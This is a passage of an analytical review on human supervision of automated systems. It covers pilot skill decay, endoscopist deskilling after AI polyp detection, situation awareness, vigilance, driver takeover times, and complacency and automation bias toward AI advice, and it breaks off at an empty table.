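In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly competently on instruments, stopped them flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots' scanning of instruments and handling of the controls had held up surprisingly well, but their mental arithmetic, sense of the aircraft's position and memory for procedures had become significantly worse.

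In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) asked whether automation has a similar effect on pilots who never stop flying. They recruited 16 Boeing 747-400 airline pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 hours' experience. The pilots flew a full simulator with different amounts of automation. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice and pointed out no problems.

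The 16 pilots mostly flew well by hand, although only two of them ever practised with all the automatic aids off. On arrival, they left the assigned course in only one of 96 hand-flown attempts. They strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 18 of those 96 attempts, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant. They had more trouble when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, a busy phase of flight, and missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

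The pilots did worse at navigation. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer and had them use older radio beacons. All had trained on beacons, but none had practised with them recently. Almost all could still tune the equipment and fly to a beacon. But four did not set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the minimum safe height for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot got through the exercise without such an error. The pilots remembered how to work the equipment but lost track of where they were and what came next.

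The pilots also faced three instrument faults, with the usual warnings secretly disabled. They nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but did not always find out what. When one altimeter misread, five pilots never compared it with the others, and all five left their assigned altitude. In the hardest test, every airspeed reading in the cockpit was false, and 15 of the 16 pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off. Half of them resolved the problem after at most two warnings, while the other half had between four and 13. Pilots who said they sometimes practised for puzzling readings did no better than the rest.

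About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and about 7% of the time when they flew by hand without aids. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that whether pilots keep their cognitive skills depends on whether they follow what the automation is doing.

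This is plausible, but the study cannot establish it. With only 16 pilots, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8. Inattentive people might also navigate badly without having lost any skill. Casner and colleagues tested each pilot once, with no earlier score for comparison, so some may never have been good at diagnosing faults. All 16 had learned to fly by hand before they relied on automation, so the results also cannot show how well pilots with less of that training would fly. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring findings on hand flying might not apply to such pilots.

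### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in July 2012. According to AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012), the sequence began when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, the autopilot disconnected, and the flight controls switched to a backup mode with less automatic protection. The BEA then lists "inappropriate control inputs that destabilized the flight path". The captain had already left the cockpit, leaving two copilots at the controls.

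The accident fits Bainbridge's second premise closely, since the crew had to take over without warning when their instruments were unreliable. Strauch adds that several speed and stall alarms sounded at once, which made the cause harder to find. He also thinks the accident shows the limits of simulators, because pilots who have practised one failure may not recognise a similar one.

The Air France accident is weaker evidence that skills decay. The BEA's list of causes shows what the pilots did wrong, but not whether they would have done better ten years earlier or in an older aircraft. When Casner and colleagues tested a group of very experienced pilots on a similar airspeed fault, half of them struggled too. That makes it less likely that the Air France crew were unusually poor pilots, but it could mean either that many pilots had lost the skill or that few had ever learned it.

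### Endoscopists and polyp detection

Colonoscopy has provided the nearest thing to a before-and-after test of how automation affects skill. An endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the procedure. The standard measure of the endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma.

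In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for patients' age and sex, they found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower.

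The later patients may have differed from the earlier ones. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with the software on. The reason for referral was unknown for over a third of the patients in the main comparison. Even with the software on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it a few months earlier. This would be expected if the later patients had fewer adenomas, although the doctors could also have been looking less carefully. The fall was largest at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, and some of it may be a return to normal after an unusually good period. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's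 *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

Even if the software did cause the fall, decay of skill is a doubtful explanation. The endoscopists had 27.6 years' experience on average, and three months is probably too short for them to have lost much of their ability to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who come to rely on such software become less motivated and less focused when it is off. That would be a change of habit, which might reverse much faster than a loss of skill.

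Two other studies found no decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period of using the software, and counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a Japanese centre for three years while half of its examination rooms had the software.

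| | Examinations without AI that were compared | Detection without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | Before AI arrived, and on days without it afterwards | Fell from 28.4% to 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced doctors | Before AI arrived, and after its removal | 28.3% and 27.2%, no significant change |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced doctors | Before AI arrived, and after its removal | 31.9% and 36.3%, no significant change |
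| Okumura and colleagues | Over three years, in rooms without AI | No decline |

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect was temporary. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped by the final measurement. But the Japanese centre was also still using it, and detection there did not fall, possibly because three years of added experience hid a small loss of skill. The Norwegian results do not rule out a modest decline either, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors runs from a 24% fall in the odds of detection to a 12% rise. These doctors had gained nothing measurable from the software while using it, so they may never have relied on it much.

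None of the three studies randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI for a period, which would be the best test. Sánchez's review *Augmentation or erosion?* (October 2026) treats findings from single before-and-after comparisons, such as the Polish one, as signals that need further testing. This seems right, and the Norwegian and Japanese results make a large, lasting loss of skill look less likely.

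Such a loss would matter when the software is off, or when it misses something the doctor would once have seen. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a US study of over 334,000 colonoscopies in which detection rose with AI whatever the doctor's level of skill. If the software is always available and works well, patients may gain overall even if doctors become somewhat worse without it.

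### What a reviewing official could lose

A reviewing official (a public employee who checks or acts on an automated system's output) has little manual skill to lose. A benefits caseworker has to know the rules and their exceptions, notice when a wage record is missing a month, ask the claimant why, and decide how far to believe the answer. A police officer with a face-recognition alert has to compare two faces and judge whether there are grounds to stop someone. These are mostly diagnostic skills, which the airline pilots seemed to have kept less well than manual skills.

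Officials may also be more likely never to acquire the skill. A caseworker who joins after the agency introduces the computer might see only flagged claims, each with a score attached, and get little sense of what an ordinary sound claim looks like. Bainbridge's point about feedback also applies, because caseworkers seldom hear about their wrongful refusals unless the claimant appeals. Even long-serving staff may therefore have learned less from experience than their managers assume. If an agency did not test its caseworkers before introducing the computer, it could mistake a long-standing lack of skill for a loss of skill.

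An agency could measure the decay of caseworkers' skill fairly directly. Before introducing the program, it could give caseworkers old files with known errors and no computer assessment, then test the same people on similar files a year later. It could run the same tests at an office without the program for comparison, and test new recruits at both offices to see whether people were still acquiring the skill. The figures for pilots and endoscopists cannot replace such a test. A simulator records exactly how far a pilot strays from the assigned height, and a laboratory can confirm that a growth is an adenoma. But two competent caseworkers may disagree about whether a claimant's explanation is believable, so the agency would first have to decide what counts as a correct answer.

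## Losing awareness of what the system is doing

A supervisor who has kept every skill can still take over badly if they do not know what state the system is in. Mica Endsley, the engineer whose 1988 definition of situation awareness became standard, divides it into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant facts, such as an aircraft's height and heading. Level 2 is understanding what those facts mean for the person's goals, and level 3 is predicting how the situation will develop in the near future.

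The crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995 shows that pilots can keep one level of awareness while losing another. In a 2000 talk, *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley describes how the crew meant to fly to a beacon called Rozo, which their map marked with the letter R. They entered R into the flight management computer, but in its database R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft banked left, away from Cali. The pilots took more than a minute to notice that they were off course and several more to work out what had happened. They then turned back towards Cali, still descending, and hit a mountain. In Endsley's reading, the pilots knew their altitude but had lost level 2 awareness, because they did not understand what the automation was doing. They also gave no sign of knowing how close the ground was. Their display showed the route clearly from above but did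 not show terrain.

### Freezing the simulation

Endsley's method of measuring awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). An experimenter stops a simulation at a random moment, blanks the screens and asks the participant about the situation. A pilot might have to give the aircraft's altitude (level 1), say whether it is above or below its assigned path (level 2), and name the aircraft that will come closest in the next two minutes (level 3). The simulation then resumes until the next freeze. The experimenter can mark each reply right or wrong by checking it against the simulator's record.

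SAGAT tests what people know, which may differ a good deal from how well informed they feel, but it also tests memory. A pilot who cannot recall the fuel level but knows which gauge to look at gets no credit. A rival method, the Situation Present Assessment Method, leaves the screens on and measures how long the participant takes to answer. In both methods the experimenter decides in advance which facts matter, and an operator may sensibly have ignored some of them.

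### The hindsight objection

Dekker (2015), in *The danger of losing situation awareness*, argues that the concept treats the mind as a mirror of the world. When the outcome is bad, investigators conclude that the mirror was faulty. Because they know the outcome, they can easily pick out the few facts that the operator missed, and then blame the operator for missing them. Everyone now knows that the letter R mattered at Cali, but for the crew it was one entry among many on a busy approach.

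This is a strong objection to the way people use the term after accidents. Endsley's talk cites a review of major airline accidents from 1989 to 1992, which found that poor situation awareness was a major causal factor in 88% of the accidents involving human error. A figure that high is unsurprising if almost any error can count as a failure to know something. The objection is weaker against experiments, because SAGAT scores do not depend on whether things later went wrong. If people with low scores recovered from failures as quickly as everyone else, that would count against the theory.

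*Broken components versus broken systems* (2015), a reply to Dekker, accepts much of the criticism but keeps the concept by arguing that systems, rather than people, lose situation awareness, because awareness is spread across the crew and their instruments. This fits the Cali accident fairly well, since the map and the database used the same letter for different places. It is less useful to experimenters, who can stop a simulation and question a pilot but can't measure the awareness of the crew and instruments together that way.

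### Watching for rare events

Endsley lists three ways automation could reduce awareness. People may watch less carefully, the automation may change or remove the feedback they used to get, or people may process information passively once they no longer have to act on it.

The classic evidence on watching comes from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who studied why British radar operators missed submarines on long wartime patrols. In his clock test, published in 1948, a pointer moved round a blank dial one step per second. Twelve times in each half hour, among roughly 1,800 steps, it jumped twice the usual distance, and the participant had to press a key. The jumps came at irregular intervals, from 45 seconds to 10 minutes apart.

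Participants missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and 26% in the second, rising to 28% over the remaining hour. This decline in the detection of rare signals during a watch is called the vigilance decrement. With 12 signals in each half hour, the average participant missed about two in the first and three in each of the others, so most of the decline came early.

Later researchers questioned what the decline meant. A participant who presses the key less often may have become less able to see the signal, or may want to be surer before responding. False alarms help distinguish the two, because they should also fall if the person has become more cautious. Caution explained much of the decline in many laboratory tasks. But people also become worse at telling signals from non-signals, especially when events come quickly and they have to compare each one with a remembered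 standard.

It is also unclear how closely the clock test resembles a job. Control room operators have several displays, some idea of when trouble is likely, and colleagues to talk to. Studies of real work have often found a smaller decline or none. The psychologist Peter Hancock argued in 2013 that experimenters partly create the decline by making people stare at something tedious that they would never choose to watch. But Mackworth's participants had 48 signals in two hours, while a pilot may go for years without a serious autopilot fault. Someone who almost never sees a signal has even less reason to expect one, so the problem could be worse in very reliable systems than the test suggests. Endsley also cites work from 1994 in which people rated the workload of monitoring as high.

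### Feedback that no longer arrives

*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 that nearly crashed into the Pacific. An engine gradually failed, but the autopilot compensated for it, so the pilot did not notice. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the aircraft stalled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. A pilot flying by hand would have had to push harder and harder on the controls to stay straight, and would probably have wondered why.

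In a 1979 experiment by Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel, participants either tracked a target with a joystick or watched an autopilot do it, and had to report when the system began to respond differently. Those using the joystick noticed sooner. They saw the same display as the others, but they could also feel their own movements and see the effects. This is good evidence that taking part helps people detect a change, but it cannot fully separate the effect of the extra feedback from that of active involvement, because the joystick users had both.

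### The navigation experiment

Endsley and Esin Kiris tried to separate the explanations in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a recommendation. Endsley and Kiris compared five levels of control:

1. The participant decided without help.
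2. The expert system made a suggestion and the participant decided.
3. The expert system chose, but acted only if the participant agreed.
4. The expert system chose and acted unless the participant vetoed it.
5. The expert system chose and acted alone.

The expert system then failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves. Those who had worked with full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked manually, and they had scored lower on awareness. The intermediate levels of automation, which left participants some part in the decision, reduced awareness less than full automation did.

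The loss of awareness was at level 2. Participants with full automation could report the basic facts about as well as the others, but had a poorer grasp of what those facts meant for the journey. Endsley and Kiris therefore blamed passive processing, since people who had stopped watching should have missed the basic facts too. Changed feedback was also an unlikely cause, because participants had the same information whatever the level of control. People choosing a route have to weigh factors such as distance and traffic against each other, but people watching a program choose can take in each fact without relating it to the rest.

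The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it works by eliminating other explanations, and at least one remains. Participants with full automation also had less practice at making the decisions during the session. This could explain some of their slowness after the failure, even if it does not explain their poorer understanding beforehand. Endsley and Kiris found that low awareness and slow decisions occurred together, but they did not show that one caused the other.

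### Ten ways to share a task

A larger experiment by Kaber and Endsley complicates this account. Thirty students saw boxes of different colours and sizes move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned points for eliminating boxes and lost points for any that reached a deadline near the centre. There were always too many boxes to eliminate, so the students needed a strategy. The work had four parts: monitoring the screen, generating options, selecting one, and carrying it out. Ten levels of automation divided these parts between student and computer in different ways.

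Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation failed three times at random and left the student to work by hand for a minute. The other two had three SAGAT freezes each.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) gives the fullest account of the results. In normal operation, people benefited most when the computer carried out the actions they had chosen. When the automation failed, this arrangement slowed their recovery. Endsley adds in her talk that recovery was slowest when people could queue tasks for the computer in advance. Someone with a long queue doesn't need to look at the screen until the queue runs out.

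The awareness scores followed a different pattern. Students were more aware, and reported a lower workload, when the computer selected the options for them. This seems to contradict the navigation experiment, where people understood less when the computer decided. One possible reason is that the boxes kept the students very busy, so handing over a decision gave them time to look around. The navigation task was less hectic, so people may have had little use for extra time. If so, taking over part of people's work can improve their awareness when they are overloaded but reduce it when they are comfortable with the workload.

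The results also mean that awareness and recovery are different, since students recovered less well when they were removed from the physical work but were more aware when they were removed from the choice. Because the freezes and the failures were in separate trials, the experiment cannot show how much a student knew when the automation failed.

Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) used a more realistic task, a simulated telerobot handling nuclear material, to compare five levels of automation. The higher levels improved performance and reduced workload during normal operation. When the automation failed, operators did better if they had been using levels that kept them more involved, and some intermediate levels also gave better awareness. These results support the main concern of the earlier studies in a setting close to the one for which Sheridan and Ferrell first proposed supervision. But the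 operators were experimental participants who met several failures in a short time, so after the first failure they were probably watching for another.

### Drivers with partial automation

Partial automation in cars has brought supervisory control to people with no special training in it. The car steers and controls its speed on some roads, and the driver has to keep watching and be ready to take over. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants to compare partially automated driving with ordinary driving. About half of the studies took place on real roads and the rest in simulators.

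The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Outcome | Difference with partial automation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 0.04 lower, not significant | 0.15 lower to 0.08 higher |
| Looking away from the road and other driving-related areas | 0.51 more | 0.29 to 0.73 more |
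| Side tasks, all studies | 0.28 more | 0.05 to 0.51 more |
| Side tasks, simulators only | 0.76 more | 0.48 to 1.03 more |
| Side tasks, real roads only | 0.11 more, not significant | 0.07 fewer to 0.29 more |

The finding on where drivers look is the most reliable. It did not differ significantly between simulators and real roads, and there was no sign of publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor striking results. It also held when Vasta and Biondi excluded glances at the instrument panel, which a driver supervising the car has some reason to check. The finding on side tasks is much weaker because three groups of participants, all in simulators, account for most of it, and the tests suggested publication bias.

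The workload result counts against the idea that drivers look away simply because automation leaves them with nothing to do. Supervising the car may itself be work. The average could also hide differences between drivers, since one study found that only those experienced with the system felt that using it reduced their workload. In almost all the studies an experimenter sat in the car, which may have made drivers behave better than usual.

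Looking away more is evidence of less watching, the first of Endsley's routes, but these studies generally did not measure what drivers knew about the traffic. A driver who glances at a field for half a second has probably missed very little. Vasta and Biondi mention US guidelines that limit a single glance away from the road to 2 seconds and the total for a task on an in-car screen to 12 seconds. An average difference in how much drivers look away does not show how often they exceed such limits.

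### Where the seconds go

The measured length of a takeover depends on what counts as its end. *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, by Schwarz, Brown and colleagues, cites a test-track study in which drivers responded to an urgent alarm in just over 2 seconds on average. They took 17 seconds when the alert built up in four stages, perhaps because it included a countdown. In another study, drivers needed about 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 seconds to fully stabilise the car.

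Schwarz and colleagues put 20 people in a large moving simulator. The simulated car was more automated than those in Vasta and Biondi's studies, and drivers could answer trivia questions on a tablet until the car signaled them to take over. After they had physically taken control, their driving took another 15 to 25 seconds to return to normal.

Suppose a driver is reading on a tablet in such a car, at 30 metres a second (108 kilometres an hour). Roadworks have closed the lane 300 metres ahead, and the alarm sounds 10 seconds before the car would reach them. The takeover might go like this:

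| Seconds after the alarm | What the driver does | Distance covered by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Hears the alarm and looks up | 30 m |
| 1 to 2 | Drops the tablet and takes the wheel | 60 m |
| 2 to 4 | Sees the cones and works out which lane is closed | 120 m |
| 4 to 6 | Checks the mirror and blind spot, and finds a gap | 180 m |
| 6 to 9 | Steers into the open lane | 270 m |
| 9 to between 17 and 27 | Steadies the steering and returns to normal driving | 510 to 810 m |

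The 2 seconds for taking the wheel and the 15 to 25 seconds for returning to normal come from the studies above, but the steps in between are invented. In this example, the driver has control of the car after 2 seconds but spends the next 4 working out what to do, because they had lost awareness of the road. A driver who had been watching would already have seen the cones and might have known about the gap.

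If the alarm came only 5 seconds ahead, the driver would still take the wheel after 2 seconds but would have 3 left, enough to brake hard but probably not to check for other cars and change lanes safely. An experiment that Schwarz and colleagues cite found much the same when it compared warnings of 5 and 7 seconds. Drivers could take over in a couple of seconds with either warning, so measuring only how fast they took the wheel would not have shown that they braked more and had less time to check their blind spots with the shorter one.

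The example also assumes that the alarm works, as it always did in the simulator. If the automation fails silently, the driver first has to notice that something is wrong. The crew at Cali took more than a minute to notice, and a car travelling at 30 metres a second covers 1.8 kilometres in a minute.

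## Complacency and automation bias

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its known reliability warrants. An operator who checks an automated pump once an hour, when its fault record warrants a check every ten minutes, is complacent and will take longer to notice a silent failure. Automation bias means relying on the machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. A doctor who reads a computer's diagnosis and then barely examines the scan shows automation bias, even if the doctor has been at the screen the whole time.

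### Machines that fail at a steady rate

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for malfunctions, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed. In one condition the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. In the other, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

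After about 20 minutes, people caught far fewer of the routine's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very well whether or not the reliability varied. Complacency in this experiment therefore came from competition between tasks, unlike the vigilance decrement, which Mackworth found in people whose only task was to watch a clock.

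Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone with three tasks has to look away from each some of the time, so even a person who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures. To show complacency, an experimenter has to work out how often the person should have looked and compare that with how often they did. In the 1993 experiment, people with the same manual tasks caught more failures when the automation's reliability varied than when it was constant, so they could probably have caught more in the constant condition too. Whether they should have depends on how much closer watching would have worsened their tracking and fuel management.

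### Errors of omission and commission

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, who studied airline pilots, distinguish two kinds of error caused by automation bias. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In an error of commission, the person follows a wrong instruction or warning from the machine without checking other evidence, or despite evidence that contradicts it. In the earlier example, a caseworker who reads all 1,000 benefit claims makes an error of omission if they overlook a faulty claim because the computer did not flag it, and an error of commission if they refuse a sound claim because the computer flagged it.

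In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on a series of experiments, Skitka asked whether people would miss the same events without an automated aid. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights, using a joystick to track a moving circle. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. Skitka told this group that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

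| What the aid did | Events | Average correct, students with the aid | Average correct, students without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Gave no instruction | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 (implied by the total) |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the aid missed almost none of the six unannounced events, while those with it missed 2.44 on average. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six. Students with the aid still did better overall because it helped them so much with the other 88 events.

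A student who always obeyed the aid would have scored 88, so the students who had it added almost nothing to its performance. If they had handled the 12 difficult events as well as the unaided students did, they would have scored about 95. On average they underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

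### Failing to look and failing to believe

An error of commission can happen because the person never checks the other evidence, or because they check it and then discount it. Skitka tried to distinguish these explanations with a written scenario. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine aircraft. The computer reported a fire in engine 1, while the gauges showed that engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the problem, each stating how reliable the computer and the gauges were.

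On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the students' average choice was 0.01. Most went with whichever source was more reliable. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had made errors of commission because they did not check the gauges, rather than because they discounted what they saw. This is probably right for her simulator, where people could check the gauges at a glance. But the scenario gave students both readings and the reliability of each, and a pilot seldom has all of that at once. The average also hides differences between students, some of whom leaned towards the computer and others towards the gauges.

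Experienced people may also think they have checked when they have not. Mosier and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots explained their decisions, they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. For example, a pilot who shuts down an engine after a false fire warning might sincerely recall other signs of a fire. An investigator who relies on the pilot's account would conclude that the pilot had weighed the evidence.

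In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias are both largely effects of attention. A person with several tasks gives less attention to the one that a machine seems to handle well. Usually nothing goes wrong, so the person sees no sign that they are checking too little, and checks even less. Noticing a failure draws their attention back to the machine. This would explain why people did better in the 1993 experiment when the automation's reliability varied.

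Parasuraman and Manzey also include cases where people look at the right display without taking in what it shows. The theory therefore also covers people who open all the relevant data and still follow bad advice. This makes it harder to test, because researchers cannot easily tell from eye movements whether someone looked inattentively or made a considered decision to trust the machine. The theory is most convincing when tasks compete for attention, and less so when someone has a single image to examine and plenty of time.

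### Training, accountability and a second person

Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices are prone to both problems, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. Skitka's second simulator experiment supports a slightly more hopeful view. She assigned 144 students to 48 two-person crews and 48 solo crews. She told some crews that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and others that they must. She taught the rest about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them, and also required them to check. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

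Crews missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and nothing Skitka tried changed that significantly. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission by about a third, from 3.84 out of six with the ordinary instructions to 2.59, but these students still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. The order to check had no significant effect, and neither did the word "Verify", which appeared beside every instruction and so didn't show which ones to check.

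Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported, in their journal article on crews and individuals, that adding a second person did not help. But the "co-pilot" had 75 multiplication problems to do, only the "pilot" could press the buttons, and both watched the same screen. The experiment is good evidence that adding a busy colleague achieves little. It is weaker evidence about a colleague whose only job is to check, or who has a separate source of information.

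Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been told this, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. An organisation could therefore declare its staff responsible without making them more careful.

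### Advice from AI systems

A doctor who consults an AI system about one image has to judge the evidence directly, with no gauge to check. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

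| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The radiologists assessed one image at a time, so competition between tasks can hardly be the main explanation. The effect may be larger or smaller in a clinic, because no patient depended on the ratings and Dratsch and colleagues wrote the false suggestions themselves.

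Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a much smaller effect. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. Half of the images came with a time limit. The AI system improved the experts' overall performance. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate. Earlier studies in other branches of medicine had found rates of 6% to 11%. Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Some of the reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI system, since experts do not always give the same estimate when they see an image again two weeks later.

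Whether a study finds automation bias also depends on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Several of the nine used workers from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who had no stake in questions such as whether a criminal would reoffend and had good reason to finish quickly. In all four studies that found no bias, experts did a task that fitted their own work. Three of the nine also met those conditions, and they found much weaker evidence of bias than the others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the system's errors if a correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI.

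In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) studied 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in an earlier survey. The cadets' trust in the algorithm matched its accuracy better than the public's did. Their training might explain the difference, but so might whatever led them to choose the army. The cadets were also volunteers who earned a small course credit. The study tested only errors of commission, because everyone had to examine the case before receiving advice.

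*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that compared the clinical notes of doctors who had help from a chatbot with those of doctors who did not. A statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers took this as compelling evidence that doctors had not directly adopted the chatbot's output. But the notes would also look alike if the chatbot mostly suggested what the doctors would have written anyway, so their similarity on average cannot rule out that doctors accepted its rare errors.

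### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a machine too little. Algorithm aversion is researchers' term for rejecting a computer's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when there is evidence that the computer is more reliable. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

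Much of the distrust comes from false alarms. In the benefits example, three out of four flagged claims were sound. A caseworker who starts ignoring the flags will be right about most of them, but will let through the 16 faulty claims that the computer flagged. Each dismissal looks sensible by itself, so the caseworker may not notice the errors.

People also tend to give too little weight to advice in general. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

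Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A pathologist who first estimates 40% tumour cells, sees an AI estimate of 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that this weight is generally rational if the advice is well intentioned and independent of the person's own estimate. People give advice a weight of about 0.3 on average, but the pathologists in Rosbach's study gave the AI estimate almost as much weight as their own. The researchers treat this as anchoring, a tendency to stay too close to a number one has seen. But giving a good second opinion nearly equal weight may be sensible, so the weight alone doesn't show that the pathologists relied on the AI too much.

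Doctors can also fail to benefit from a capable system even when they don't openly reject its advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions a randomised study of written cases in which access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023, did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. The doctors may have dismissed good suggestions, or asked questions that did not produce them. A later trial with patient care tasks found a modest improvement.

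The same reviewer can show both automation bias and distrust, accepting the machine's wrong outputs because they look plausible and rejecting some of its correct ones because they look odd.

### When following the machine is rational

Someone who follows a reliable machine without checking will sometimes be wrong, but may be wrong less often than someone who checks badly. Suppose a machine gets a share e of its cases wrong. A reviewer catches and corrects a share h of these errors, but also wrongly overrides a share f of the correct outputs. In N cases, the machine makes N × e errors. After review, the number is:

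N × [e × (1 − h) + f × (1 − e)]

The first part is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer introduces. Review lowers the total only if the reviewer corrects more errors than they introduce, which means h × e must be greater than f × (1 − e).

| Cases | Machine errors (e) | Errors caught (h) | Correct outputs overridden (f) | Errors before review | Missed by the reviewer | Added by the reviewer | Errors after review |
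|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
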